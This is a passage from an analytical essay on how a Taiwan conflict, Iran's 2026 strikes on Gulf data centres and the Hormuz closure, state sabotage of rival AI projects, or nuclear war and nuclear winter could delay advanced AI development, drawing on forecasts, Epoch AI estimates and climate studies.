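| Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% | Manifold, mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% | Polymarket, summer 2026 |
| Invasion before 2030 | 35% | Manifold, spring 2026 |
| Invasion by 2028, 2030 and 2035 | 20%, 30% and 41% | Metaculus, mid-2025 |
| Full-scale blockade by 2030 and 2035 | 40% and 70% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
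| China controls at least half of Taiwan before 2030 | 13% | Metaculus, November 2025 |

The blockade odds are surprisingly high compared with Bloomberg's "low probability", and they come from only 90 forecasters. Metaculus users also gave China a much smaller chance of controlling half of Taiwan than of invading it, which suggests they think an invasion would have a good chance of failing or stalling, though even a failed invasion could wreck Taiwan's chip factories.

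Newer evidence points to a lower risk in the next year. American officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi told the armed forces to be ready by 2027, but his anti-corruption campaign has disrupted their preparations and left only two active members, including Xi, on the seven-seat commission that runs the military. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, had already suggested in March that China might be losing both its ability to attack and its sense of urgency. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) calls the 2027 countdown a mirage.

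The same American officials are more worried about 2028 and after. China's government hopes that Taiwan's 2028 election will bring in friendlier leaders. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row, China may find force more attractive. One official said that 2028 would then become "pretty sporty". The Metaculus forecast from mid-2025 instead implies an annual risk of about 9% between 2026 and 2028, 7% between 2028 and 2030, and 3% after that. If the officials are right, some of the early risk has moved to the end of the decade.

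The simplest reply to the essay is that advanced AI may arrive before a war does. If the risk of a war is 5% per year, the chance that one starts is about 14% within three years and about 40% within ten. People who agree with the heads of the AI companies that advanced AI is only a few years away can therefore treat Taiwan as a fairly small correction to their forecast, but people who expect it in the late 2030s cannot. The essay concedes that those who are confident of very fast progress before 2030 should give its argument less weight.

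New fabs outside Taiwan also weaken the argument, but they will take time. If Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right that the United States will depend on Taiwan until at least 2030, it will still rely heavily on the island in 2028 and 2029, when American officials expect the danger to be higher.

### Do the chips protect Taiwan or endanger it?

Many people believe that Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield", protecting the island because a war would hurt everyone, including China. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of the world's output, which is more than the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic cost. If every industry that uses chips stopped, the loss would exceed 15%. China also has a lot of trade to lose, since it receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Vision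 of Humanity. But Vision of Humanity adds that the chip industry might also tempt China to seize it.

Pham and Scholten doubt that the amount of trade deters war. Russia sold large amounts of oil and gas abroad but still invaded Ukraine, because it could find other buyers. They think war is much less attractive when it would cut the attacker off from something nobody else can supply, such as ASML's machines. If TSMC could make chips with only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the fabs and immediately lead the industry. But TSMC depends on foreign suppliers, so seizing the fabs would not give China that lead.

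This is a good argument against invading Taiwan to *use* its fabs, but a much weaker one against invading to *deny* them to the United States, since stopping the fabs would be enough. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry about denial. They suggest that Chinese leaders might attack if they came to believe that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage through AI. China now has less to lose if production ends, because American export controls have cut it off from the best chips made in Taiwan. The temptation would be greatest before the new American fabs are ready, because a later attack would do less damage to American AI.

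Powers-Riggs and Bresnick treat the fear of falling permanently behind in AI as an extra incentive for China to go to war, and say that politics will remain its main reason to act or to wait. They are unsure whether Xi thinks artificial general intelligence is close. China's AI industry has focused largely on practical uses such as robotics, and its economy is fragile. Chinese models have also gained ground since their article appeared. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that most observers now measure the American lead in months, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 alarmed American companies in July 2026. A country only months behind has less reason to start a war over AI, although that could change if an American company made a sudden breakthrough.

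Stopping the supply of new chips would do little to delay a breakthrough that is only a year away. To gain much time, China would have to attack several years before the breakthrough, when its leaders would have the least reason to be sure that one was coming. They might still attack in a panic, or because they misjudged how long the existing chips would last. Fear of American AI could therefore contribute to a war, but seems unlikely to cause one without a political crisis over Taiwan.

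Goldstein has almost the opposite worry, that TSMC's investments in the United States could give Americans a reason to join a war they should stay out of. By that reasoning, the silicon shield might work by making American intervention more likely, but it could also turn a short local war into a long one. Bloomberg Economics expects Taiwan's defences to collapse quickly without American help, and expects a longer and wider war if the United States joins.

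### Who would lose more?

China's economy would suffer more than America's, mainly because China would lose trade with several of its biggest customers at once. Bloomberg estimates that a war would reduce output in the first year by 11% in China and 6.6% in the United States, and that a one-year blockade would reduce it by 8.9% and 3.2%. The American figures may be too low, because they leave out a possible ban on Chinese mineral exports and may understate a crash in AI shares.

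The United States would lose more of its supply of AI chips than China would. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Nvidia's newest AI platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and TSMC also makes OpenAI's first in-house chip. China's regulators are considering a rule that would stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made abroad. China seems to be preparing for a future without TSMC, though its own chips are still worse than TSMC's and harder to make in large numbers.

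Even so, the United States would start with about seven times as much installed AI compute as China. If the American stock stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need almost three years to catch up. China might not keep up that pace, because it still gets some of its chips from abroad. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that in a war the United States would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, and could still use Intel's fabs and TSMC's in Arizona. The essay suggests that the United States could well keep much of its lead, but expresses uncertainty about this.

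*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines the conflicts over Ukraine and Iran growing into a world war. Taiwan falls and economic warfare bursts America's AI bubble, while China's AI industry becomes the world's best by 2030. A commenter replied that a collapse in trade between America and China would hold back AI in both countries. American AI companies depend on investors, so a financial crash could hurt them faster than a chip shortage would. But their data centres would survive the crash, and a government at war would have a strong reason to pay for them.

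These disagreements come partly from measuring different things. The Council on Foreign Relations looks at who needs Taiwan's future production, and by that measure the United States is more vulnerable. Counting the chips already installed suggests that China has more to fear from a freeze, because it would be stuck with the smaller stock. The length of the war also matters, because the existing stock would decide who was ahead in a war of a few months, but over five years the lead would go to whichever country could build more fabs at home.

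A negotiated end to the crisis could change the balance between the United States and China more than the fighting. To end a blockade, the United States might agree to relax its export controls, or even let China have technology from TSMC or ASML. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers this a major risk, especially if American leaders did not yet think advanced AI was close and saw the chips as ordinary goods. China could then gain more AI compute from a blockade that left every fab standing than from an invasion that destroyed them. If, during the war, leaders on both sides instead came to see AI as decisive, they might attack each other's fabs and data centres.

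## Can attacks on data centres and trade routes halt AI development?

Iran has attacked data centres and merchant ships since the end of February 2026, and AI development has continued. Destroying data centres would probably delay advanced AI by years only if an attacker hit most of the world's AI compute or kept attacking for a long time. Closing a trade route would matter most if it kept fuel or an essential material from the chip factories of Taiwan and South Korea. Nine months of disruption in the Strait of Hormuz do not seem to have cut off those supplies.

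### What did Iran's strikes destroy?

The United States and Israel began an air war against Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and neighbouring Gulf states. Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge* that, within days, drones directly hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other organisations. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

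*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the strikes were probably the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in any war. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because of its part in the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military uses Amazon's cloud service, AWS, including to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is unclear whether the strikes affected any of this work.

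AWS plans for the loss of a building by giving each of its 39 data-centre regions at least three "availability zones", which are separate sites within 100 kilometres of each other that can take over each other's work. Iran hit two of the three zones in the UAE at once, and one zone in Bahrain lost power. About 60 AWS services failed, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment companies and delivery apps in the Gulf had outages, but the disruption did not spread to the rest of the world.

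Repairs went worse than AWS first suggested. In early March the company reported progress in the UAE. In mid-September it announced that it could not restore one of the three UAE zones or the Bahrain region, where several zones had by then been damaged, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers had moved to other regions by then, but customers could not recover data they had kept only at the lost sites. Zones in a region are close together so that they can share work quickly, which also means the same war can reach them. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that backup between zones has limits when an attack destroys several sites in one region.

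The loss to AI was small. Neither the AWS sites nor an Oracle site that Iran also attacked were AI data centres. Amazon kept to its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and its investments in Louisiana alone came to about $18 billion that year. The slow repair is a poor guide to how long it would take to rebuild an American AI site, because AWS was working in a war zone and could move its customers elsewhere.

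### Why did Epoch AI expect the Hormuz closure to matter so little?

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, ships carried about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas through it, along with about a third of the world's helium, most of it from Qatar. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea generate 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and as an inert gas.

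Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (10 April 2026), published six weeks into the war, considered what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months. The war had already raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 8% of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, this electricity cost about $3 billion, roughly 3% of the company's revenue.

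TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit, so it could pay far more for power. If the price of power rises k-fold, the extra cost as a share of revenue is:

extra cost = 0.03 × (k − 1)

A doubling of the power price would cost TSMC 3% of its revenue, and a tenfold rise would cost 27%. The price would have to rise almost eighteenfold to wipe out an operating profit of 50% of revenue. TSMC could also pass the cost on to Nvidia. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, about $10,000. If power is 3% of that $10,000, it accounts for only $300 of the chip's price. For comparison, Epoch AI cites a forecast that European gas prices would almost quadruple if the strait stayed closed for a year.

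A physical shortage of gas would be more dangerous than a high price, because it might force Taiwan to ration electricity. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut off electricity to other businesses before their fabs. A large exporting country had also promised Taiwan gas, and the United States would have strong reasons to help if chip production were at risk.

Most AI data centres are in the United States, where gas prices stayed stable. American export terminals were already full before the war, so buyers in Europe and Asia could not import more American gas. Data centres on those continents had to pay more, but existing ones were unlikely to shut down as a result. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, rents for over $15,000 a year and uses about $1,000 of electricity in that time at American prices. Planned data centres were more at risk, since an increase of 10% to 20% in total costs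 could make a project with thin margins unprofitable. Companies might then build in the United States instead.

By one estimate, chipmakers use 24% of the world's helium supply. If a third of that supply disappeared, they would need about 36% of what was left, and they could outbid most other users. Epoch AI thought this would be enough to protect AI chip production, though it was less confident about helium than about electricity.

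It identified the loss of Gulf investment as the highest risk. The Gulf states have reportedly promised about $300 billion for AI in total, and the money comes largely from oil and gas exports. Losing it would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Microsoft or Google, which can pay for data centres from their own profits. But Gulf investment in AI is tens of billions of dollars per year, while global spending on AI infrastructure may soon exceed $1 trillion per year.

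Iran also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction for OpenAI. The first stage would draw more than a gigawatt of power, and the finished site would draw five. Even so, Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. It expected the war to have no large effect on AI unless the fighting escalated dramatically or severely damaged the world economy.

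### What happened after April?

The closure lasted long enough to test the forecast. A ceasefire on 8 April did not reopen the strait for long, and a memorandum to end the war, signed in June, broke down on 8 July after Iran struck several ships. In late September, *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) described a stalemate in which a dozen commodity vessels crossed in a weekend. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* reported that transponder-visible crossings were down to 6% of their pre-war level by early December, and that Iran had carried out 33 strikes on merchant ships in November.

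Those counts overstate the loss of oil, because many tankers cross with their location transponders off. In mid-October, oil flows through the strait were about 82% of their pre-war level. With pipelines and other routes included, the Middle East was exporting slightly more oil than before the war.

Helium is a better test, since the disruption lasted. About 30% of the world's supply was still cut off in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Taiwan was badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports, which threatened to worsen the shortage. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*,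 took the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the disruption to last.

Buyers quickly found another source of helium. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by mid-July the United States had become the main supplier of helium and similar gases to all three. The memory maker SK Hynix had said early in the war that it had enough stock and saw almost no chance of being affected. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American chipmaker, reported that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. In November a chemist told Marketplace she had not heard of any company shutting down a plant.

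That is weak evidence about total chip output, since a fab can lose some production without closing. But a large loss would have been hard to hide from AI companies competing for every chip. Anthropic's huge computing bill for July to September could reflect higher chip prices rather than higher output, but it does not suggest that the industry had run out of chips. Epoch AI's forecast about fabs seems to have been right.

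The switch to American helium has left chipmakers with less in reserve. The United States supplies about a third of the world's helium, as the Gulf did before the war. If both supplies failed, chipmakers would need almost three quarters of the remaining helium, which hospitals also need for MRI scanners. Neon could replace helium in some uses but might cost 10,000 times as much. The American government sold its helium reserve in 2024 and added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

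The effect on Gulf investment is less clear. Saudi Arabia and the UAE said in March that they did not plan to change their investment strategies, and the recovery in oil exports suggests they still had money to invest by the autumn. But building in the region may become more expensive. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, and a former American official has suggested sites there may need missile defences. If companies decide the Gulf is too dangerous, they will probably build much of the same capacity elsewhere.

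The war also threatened undersea cables. Kahn notes that 17 of them pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Cutting them would disrupt online services, including AI services. It would do much less to stop the training of new models, because training mostly takes place inside individual data centres or groups of nearby ones.

### Would states attack a rival's AI project?

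Iran hit data centres in a war that had other causes. A state might also attack them to stop AI development. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could deter any country from racing to superintelligence.

A state close to building superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps dominate its rivals. The rivals have a reason to stop the project either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they also have the means, because AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect. Any state that raced ahead should therefore expect sabotage before it finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that helped restrain the nuclear powers in the Cold War. In their view, it already exists, and the resulting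 stalemate may postpone superintelligence.

The attacks could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could escape the threat by building its data centres deep underground, since this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

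"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments keep the standoff stable by making clear in advance what would provoke an attack and by building large data centres far from cities. It also proposes inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. If all of this worked, the threat of attack alone could delay advanced AI. This delay would be an example of what David Chalmers calls active prevention, and it would last only as long as governments believed the threat.

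An attacker would find it hard to choose the right moment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Leaders may do nothing while superintelligence is still theoretical because they dismiss it as science fiction, and then have very little time to act once the danger is obvious. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that AI systems doing AI research could fit a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, if a government took three months to notice the danger and decide whether to attack, AI would meanwhile make as much progress as it previously made in two and a half years.

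Attacks may also fail to stop AI development. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. The United States has several leading AI companies, which use data centres in many places and can keep copies of their models and code. Spoiling one training run might delay one company by a few months. To hold back the whole country, an attacker would have to disrupt every leading project repeatedly, without the companies learning to defend themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that deterrence needs only a believable threat, but a threat deters a country less if it expects to recover in a few months.

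The most serious objection is that an attack could lead to a wider war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who think mutual sabotage probably won't work. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take the same risk if it saw a rival close to a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

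Covert sabotage therefore seems much more likely than missile strikes, and it would probably cause delays of months. The war with Iran gives MAIM only limited support. It shows that a state will strike commercial data centres once a war has started. But Iran was already under heavy attack, has no nuclear weapons, and hit sites in small neighbouring countries, so its behaviour is weak evidence of whether China or the United States would strike first in peacetime.

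### How much would an attacker have to destroy?

Chip production is now so large compared with the existing stock that factories could replace even huge losses quickly. Suppose that the world's stock of AI compute would have kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, and call the stock at the time of an attack C₀. Production then adds (3ᵗ − 1)C₀ over the next t years. If the attack destroys a share f of the stock, production has made up the loss when 3ᵗ − 1 = f, so:

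t = ln(1 + f)/ln 3

| Share of the world's AI compute destroyed | Comparable to | Time to replace the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | The most that Epoch AI thought the Gulf might ever host | 1 month |
| 50% | Half of all AI data centres | 4 months |
| 72% | All AI data centres in the United States | 6 months |
| 100% | Every AI data centre in the world | 8 months |

If new chips could be used as soon as they left the factory, these times would also be the longest possible delays to advanced AI. After a small attack, chips could be used almost that quickly. After a large one, companies would have plenty of chips but too few buildings and power connections, because they would have to replace the lost sites while building those already planned. The largest data centres take up to two years to build in peacetime. A country under attack would probably need longer, and investors might refuse to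 pay for sites that an enemy could hit again. Losing half of the world's AI data centres might therefore delay advanced AI by between four months and two years.

A longer delay would require repeated attacks or the loss of the fabs. To stop the stock from growing, an attacker would have to destroy about two thirds of it every year, including new sites as they opened. Destroying Taiwan's fabs would hold back AI for longer with far fewer strikes.

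Attacking most American data centres would mean striking many sites across a nuclear-armed country. The United States would almost certainly treat this as the start of a full-scale war. If that war turned nuclear, the loss of cities, power stations and skilled people would soon hinder AI development much more than the loss of the data centres.

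## What would a nuclear war do to AI development?

A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia or China could set advanced AI back by generations. A war with only a few weapons would probably delay it by months, or by up to five years if the weapons destroyed Taiwan's chip factories. A war between India and Pakistan would destroy little of the AI industry directly, so its effect would depend mostly on how much the smoke from burning cities cooled the world's farmland. None of these wars is likely to prevent advanced AI permanently unless the survivors fail to rebuild.

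According to *Extinction of the human species*, the world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, and the United States and Russia own almost 90% of them. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes four scenarios for researchers to model: a single detonation, a war between regional powers using 150 warheads, and wars between major powers using 400 or 2,000 warheads. Some earlier studies assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, but the National Academies consider it more likely that a country would fire about half.

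### A few weapons

A leader losing a conventional war, perhaps over Taiwan, might use one or two nuclear weapons. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, suggests that such a leader might expect to avoid defeat and deter the enemy from responding. Even one weapon could destroy the centre of a large city, but a few burning cities would produce too little smoke to cause a global famine.

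The economic damage could reach much further than the fires. The National Academies warn that a local shock could spread through supply chains, financial markets and communications. Investors might stop funding new data centres for a year or two, while existing ones kept running. If weapons hit San Francisco or London, AI companies would also lose many of their researchers.

A nuclear war would set back AI development most if it destroyed Taiwan's chip fabs. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, which models attacks on compute, notes that the world has fewer than about ten leading chip and packaging plants. Destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of the future chip supply for years, so a handful of warheads could set back AI as much as a long conventional war over Taiwan.

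In the model, attacks on compute and its supply chain cause a delay of roughly one to five years, or at most three if they come in the last year before superintelligence. These figures do not apply to a full nuclear war, because the model assumes that the country under attack keeps building data centres as planned. That is plausible if the country has lost its chip supply, but not if it has lost its largest cities.

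### How could burning cities cause a famine?

Nuclear winter is the global cooling that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. It would happen in five steps:

1. The heat and blast of the explosions set cities on fire.
2. Some fires merge into firestorms, whose strong columns of rising air carry soot upwards.
3. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash it out, so it spreads around the world and stays for years.
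4. Less sunlight reaches the ground, which becomes colder and drier.
5. Harvests fail, countries stop exporting food, and people starve.

The best-known estimates of the famine come from Xia and colleagues (2022), who ran models of the climate, crops and fisheries with six different amounts of soot. The first five rows of the table cover wars between India and Pakistan, and the last covers a war between the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

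| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Deaths from the explosions | Change in world food supply in year 2 | People without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 0.3 billion |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 0.9 billion |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
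| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, so the food supply rises in the first row even though harvests fall by about 7%. With 150 million tonnes of soot, farmland is up to 14.8°C colder and crop production falls by about 90%.

They also assume that all international food trade stops, and in the smallest war the loss of trade matters more than the cold. The same method shows that about 350 million people would be without food if trade ended but harvests stayed normal. If food were shared perfectly, none were wasted and all animal feed went to people, the world could feed everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

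The famine could be milder than this if farmers switched to hardier crops or factories made food without sunlight. It could also be worse, because the model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The model also omits the further harm from soot damaging the ozone layer and letting through more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia.

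### How much soot would rise?

Xia and colleagues take the amount of soot as given, and this is the most disputed part of the chain. A simple formula for the soot that reaches the stratosphere is:

S = P · m · b · e · r

P is the number of people living in the areas that burn, m is the burnable material per person, b is the share of that material that burns, e is the soot produced per tonne burnt, and r is the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere. Because the terms multiply, modest errors in several of them can compound into a huge one.

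*Nuclear winter scepticism* discusses an argument that an influential 2008 estimate of the soot from a nuclear war was too high in six separate ways, by factors of 1.5, 2, 2, 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 4 to 13. Multiplying the midpoints gives an overestimate of about 191-fold, and the full range is 48-fold to 468-fold. Dividing the estimated 150 million tonnes by 191 leaves less than one million, which would probably not cause a famine. A critic disputes several of the factors, including the one for the number of warheads, because the two largest nuclear powers could also bring stored weapons into use during a long war.

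Newer evidence on m points the other way. Earlier studies assumed 11 tonnes of burnable material per person in rich countries. *COMBUST* (Uhl, Cook and colleagues, 2025) mapped buildings, their contents and cars across the United States and found 16 to 24 tonnes per person. If nothing else changed, soot from American cities would roughly double. But about three quarters of the material is in single-family houses, many in spread-out suburbs where a firestorm may be less likely to form.

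Research groups disagree most about firestorms. According to a comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, scientists at Rutgers University expect firestorms to lift large amounts of soot. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, think firestorms are very unlikely, though they studied only smaller weapons. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, did not estimate how likely firestorms are, but found a significant chance of soot rising high if they do form.

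The Los Alamos simulations also used dry air. In a real plume, moisture condenses and releases heat, which carries smoke much higher. This weakens the Los Alamos argument that little soot would rise from a firestorm, but it doesn't settle whether firestorms would form in modern cities.

Researchers also disagree about how long the soot would stay in the atmosphere. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) simulated the effects of 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot with a Canadian climate model not previously used for this purpose. In their simulations, more than two thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in other models. The world was only about 0.2°C to 0.6°C cooler six to fifteen years after the war. With 12 million tonnes, it was slightly warmer than normal in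 the first summer.

This result is a good reason to doubt precise famine forecasts, but it does not show that a large war would be harmless. The Canadian model represents the stratosphere coarsely and became unstable above about 40 million tonnes of soot. The share of soot that reached the upper atmosphere also grew with the amount released, so results for a small war may not hold for a large one.

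The National Academies reviewed the whole chain without running their own models, and did not endorse either side. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cause substantial cooling, but disagree about whether a lot would get there. The National Academies recommend that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

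Ross thinks institutional interests help explain the dispute. University scientists tend to predict severe cooling, while the sceptics tend to work at laboratories that design nuclear weapons, which would be less useful if a successful first strike also starved the attacker. Ross accepts that some of the sceptics' criticism is fair, and having an interest in the answer does not make either side's physics wrong. For a full exchange, anything from a few million to 150 million tonnes of soot still seems possible.

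### A war between India and Pakistan

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would kill many software engineers and disrupt the companies that employ them, but most AI laboratories and data centres would be undamaged. Neither country has leading-edge chip factories, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China.

Food could be a bigger problem. The next table shows the modelled change in food supply for the two leading AI countries in the second year, again assuming that there is no trade and that people eat half of the animal feed.

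| Soot (million tonnes) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +71% | −2% |
| 16 | −1% | −41% |
| 27 | −33% | −60% |
| 37 | −60% | −75% |
| 47 | −79% | −82% |

The United States grows so much animal feed that it could feed itself after a war that released 16 million tonnes of soot. China would be severely short of food at that level. Taiwan and South Korea import much of their food, so their chip factories would depend on other countries still trading with them. The United States would have a strong reason to send them grain in exchange for chips, and if the war released only 5 million tonnes of soot, it would have plenty of grain to spare.

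If a war put 5 million tonnes of soot or less into the atmosphere, advanced AI would probably arrive a few months to two years late, mainly because of financial panic and interrupted trade. With 16 to 27 million tonnes, the delay could be two to ten years, depending on whether Taiwan and South Korea could feed their workers and keep their chip factories open. These estimates are rough and would be too pessimistic if Cheung and colleagues are right about how quickly soot disappears.

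With 47 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, the United States and China would each lose about four fifths of their food. Their governments would have little attention left for AI, and its development could be set back by generations. But producing this much soot would take 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each, more than India and Pakistan are thought to own. A delay is therefore much more likely than such a setback.

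### A war between the United States and Russia or China

A full nuclear exchange would hit the AI industry directly. The scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot assumes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany. It gives a rough idea of what might survive, although it was not designed with AI in mind.

| What AI needs | Where most of it is | Under attack in the scenario? |
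|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | United States, then China | Yes |
| AI researchers | San Francisco, London and a few Chinese cities | Yes |
| Specialty chemicals for chips | Japan | Yes |
| Leading chip factories | Taiwan | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | No |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | No |

A real war could easily include the Netherlands, which belongs to NATO; South Korea, which hosts American troops; and Taiwan, where the war might have begun. Even if all three escaped attack, their factories would lose essential suppliers. ASML, for example, gets the mirrors for its EUV machines from Germany.

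Some data centres would probably survive, since many new ones are far from large cities. But in *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars (2026) expect the largest campuses to become high-value targets in future wars. Surviving sites would still need electricity. The war could destroy power stations, and nuclear explosions high above the ground could damage whole grids with electromagnetic pulses.

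If little soot reached the stratosphere, several billion people would survive in countries that no one had bombed. They would still have textbooks, many engineers and perhaps some working chip factories. The United States and China would lose most of their large cities, along with the companies and investors that now pay for AI. Rebuilding the chip supply chain might take one to three decades, and AI research would probably be slow in the meantime, which could delay advanced AI by about as long. Nobody has modelled this case, so the estimate is very uncertain.

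A severe nuclear winter would be much worse. If 150 million tonnes of soot entered the atmosphere, the United States, China and Russia would each lose about 99% of their food supply, and most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. AI training would stop almost everywhere. If states and industries collapsed too, the survivors would probably need generations to rebuild them.

Fewer warheads might not be enough to avoid this. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, the National Academies' scenario of 2,000 warheads would produce about 68 million tonnes. The total would fall to 16 million tonnes, the level at which the United States could still feed itself, only if the standard estimate of soot per weapon were also about four times too high. An error of that size is well within the range of the dispute, but even then the United States would have to harvest and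 distribute food after losing many of its cities.

According to *Extinction of the human species*, a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. A full exchange would therefore set back AI development or delay it for a long time, and would prevent advanced AI only if the survivors never recovered.

### Could the countries that survived make or run AI chips?

Australia, New Zealand and parts of South America are most likely to keep some industry after a severe nuclear winter. They are far from the probable targets, and the oceans around them would moderate the cold. In the model Xia and colleagues used, Australia's wheat harvest holds up well even with 150 million tonnes of soot. This may be too optimistic, because the model represents all wheat as spring wheat. Xia and colleagues also expect many refugees to head for Australia and New Zealand.

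Having enough food would not guarantee a working economy. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, plans for a complete end to trade, even with Australia. New Zealand would then have to manage without imported fuel, medicines and machine parts. Australia has more industry, but it imports most of its liquid fuel.

None of these countries could make advanced AI chips alone, because they have no leading-edge fabs, no makers of EUV machines and no producers of high-bandwidth memory. They might be able to make much simpler chips after some years, but their engineers would be needed first in farming, transport and medicine.

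Survivors could use the AI chips they already had to run today's trained models, perhaps to help with farming or engineering. A thousand chips need only about a megawatt, plus some power for cooling. New Zealand and Brazil get much of their electricity from hydroelectric dams, which need no imported fuel.

Suppose these countries held 1% of the world's AI compute when the war began. If the world's stock had been tripling every year, their share would equal the entire world's stock about four years earlier. At failure rates of 10% to 20% per year, 37% to 14% of the chips would still work after ten years. Research could continue on a small scale, and advanced AI might be close enough for this to matter. But a country short of food and spare parts would probably use its chips for urgent practical work, and few leading AI researchers live in these countries.

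### How likely is a nuclear war?

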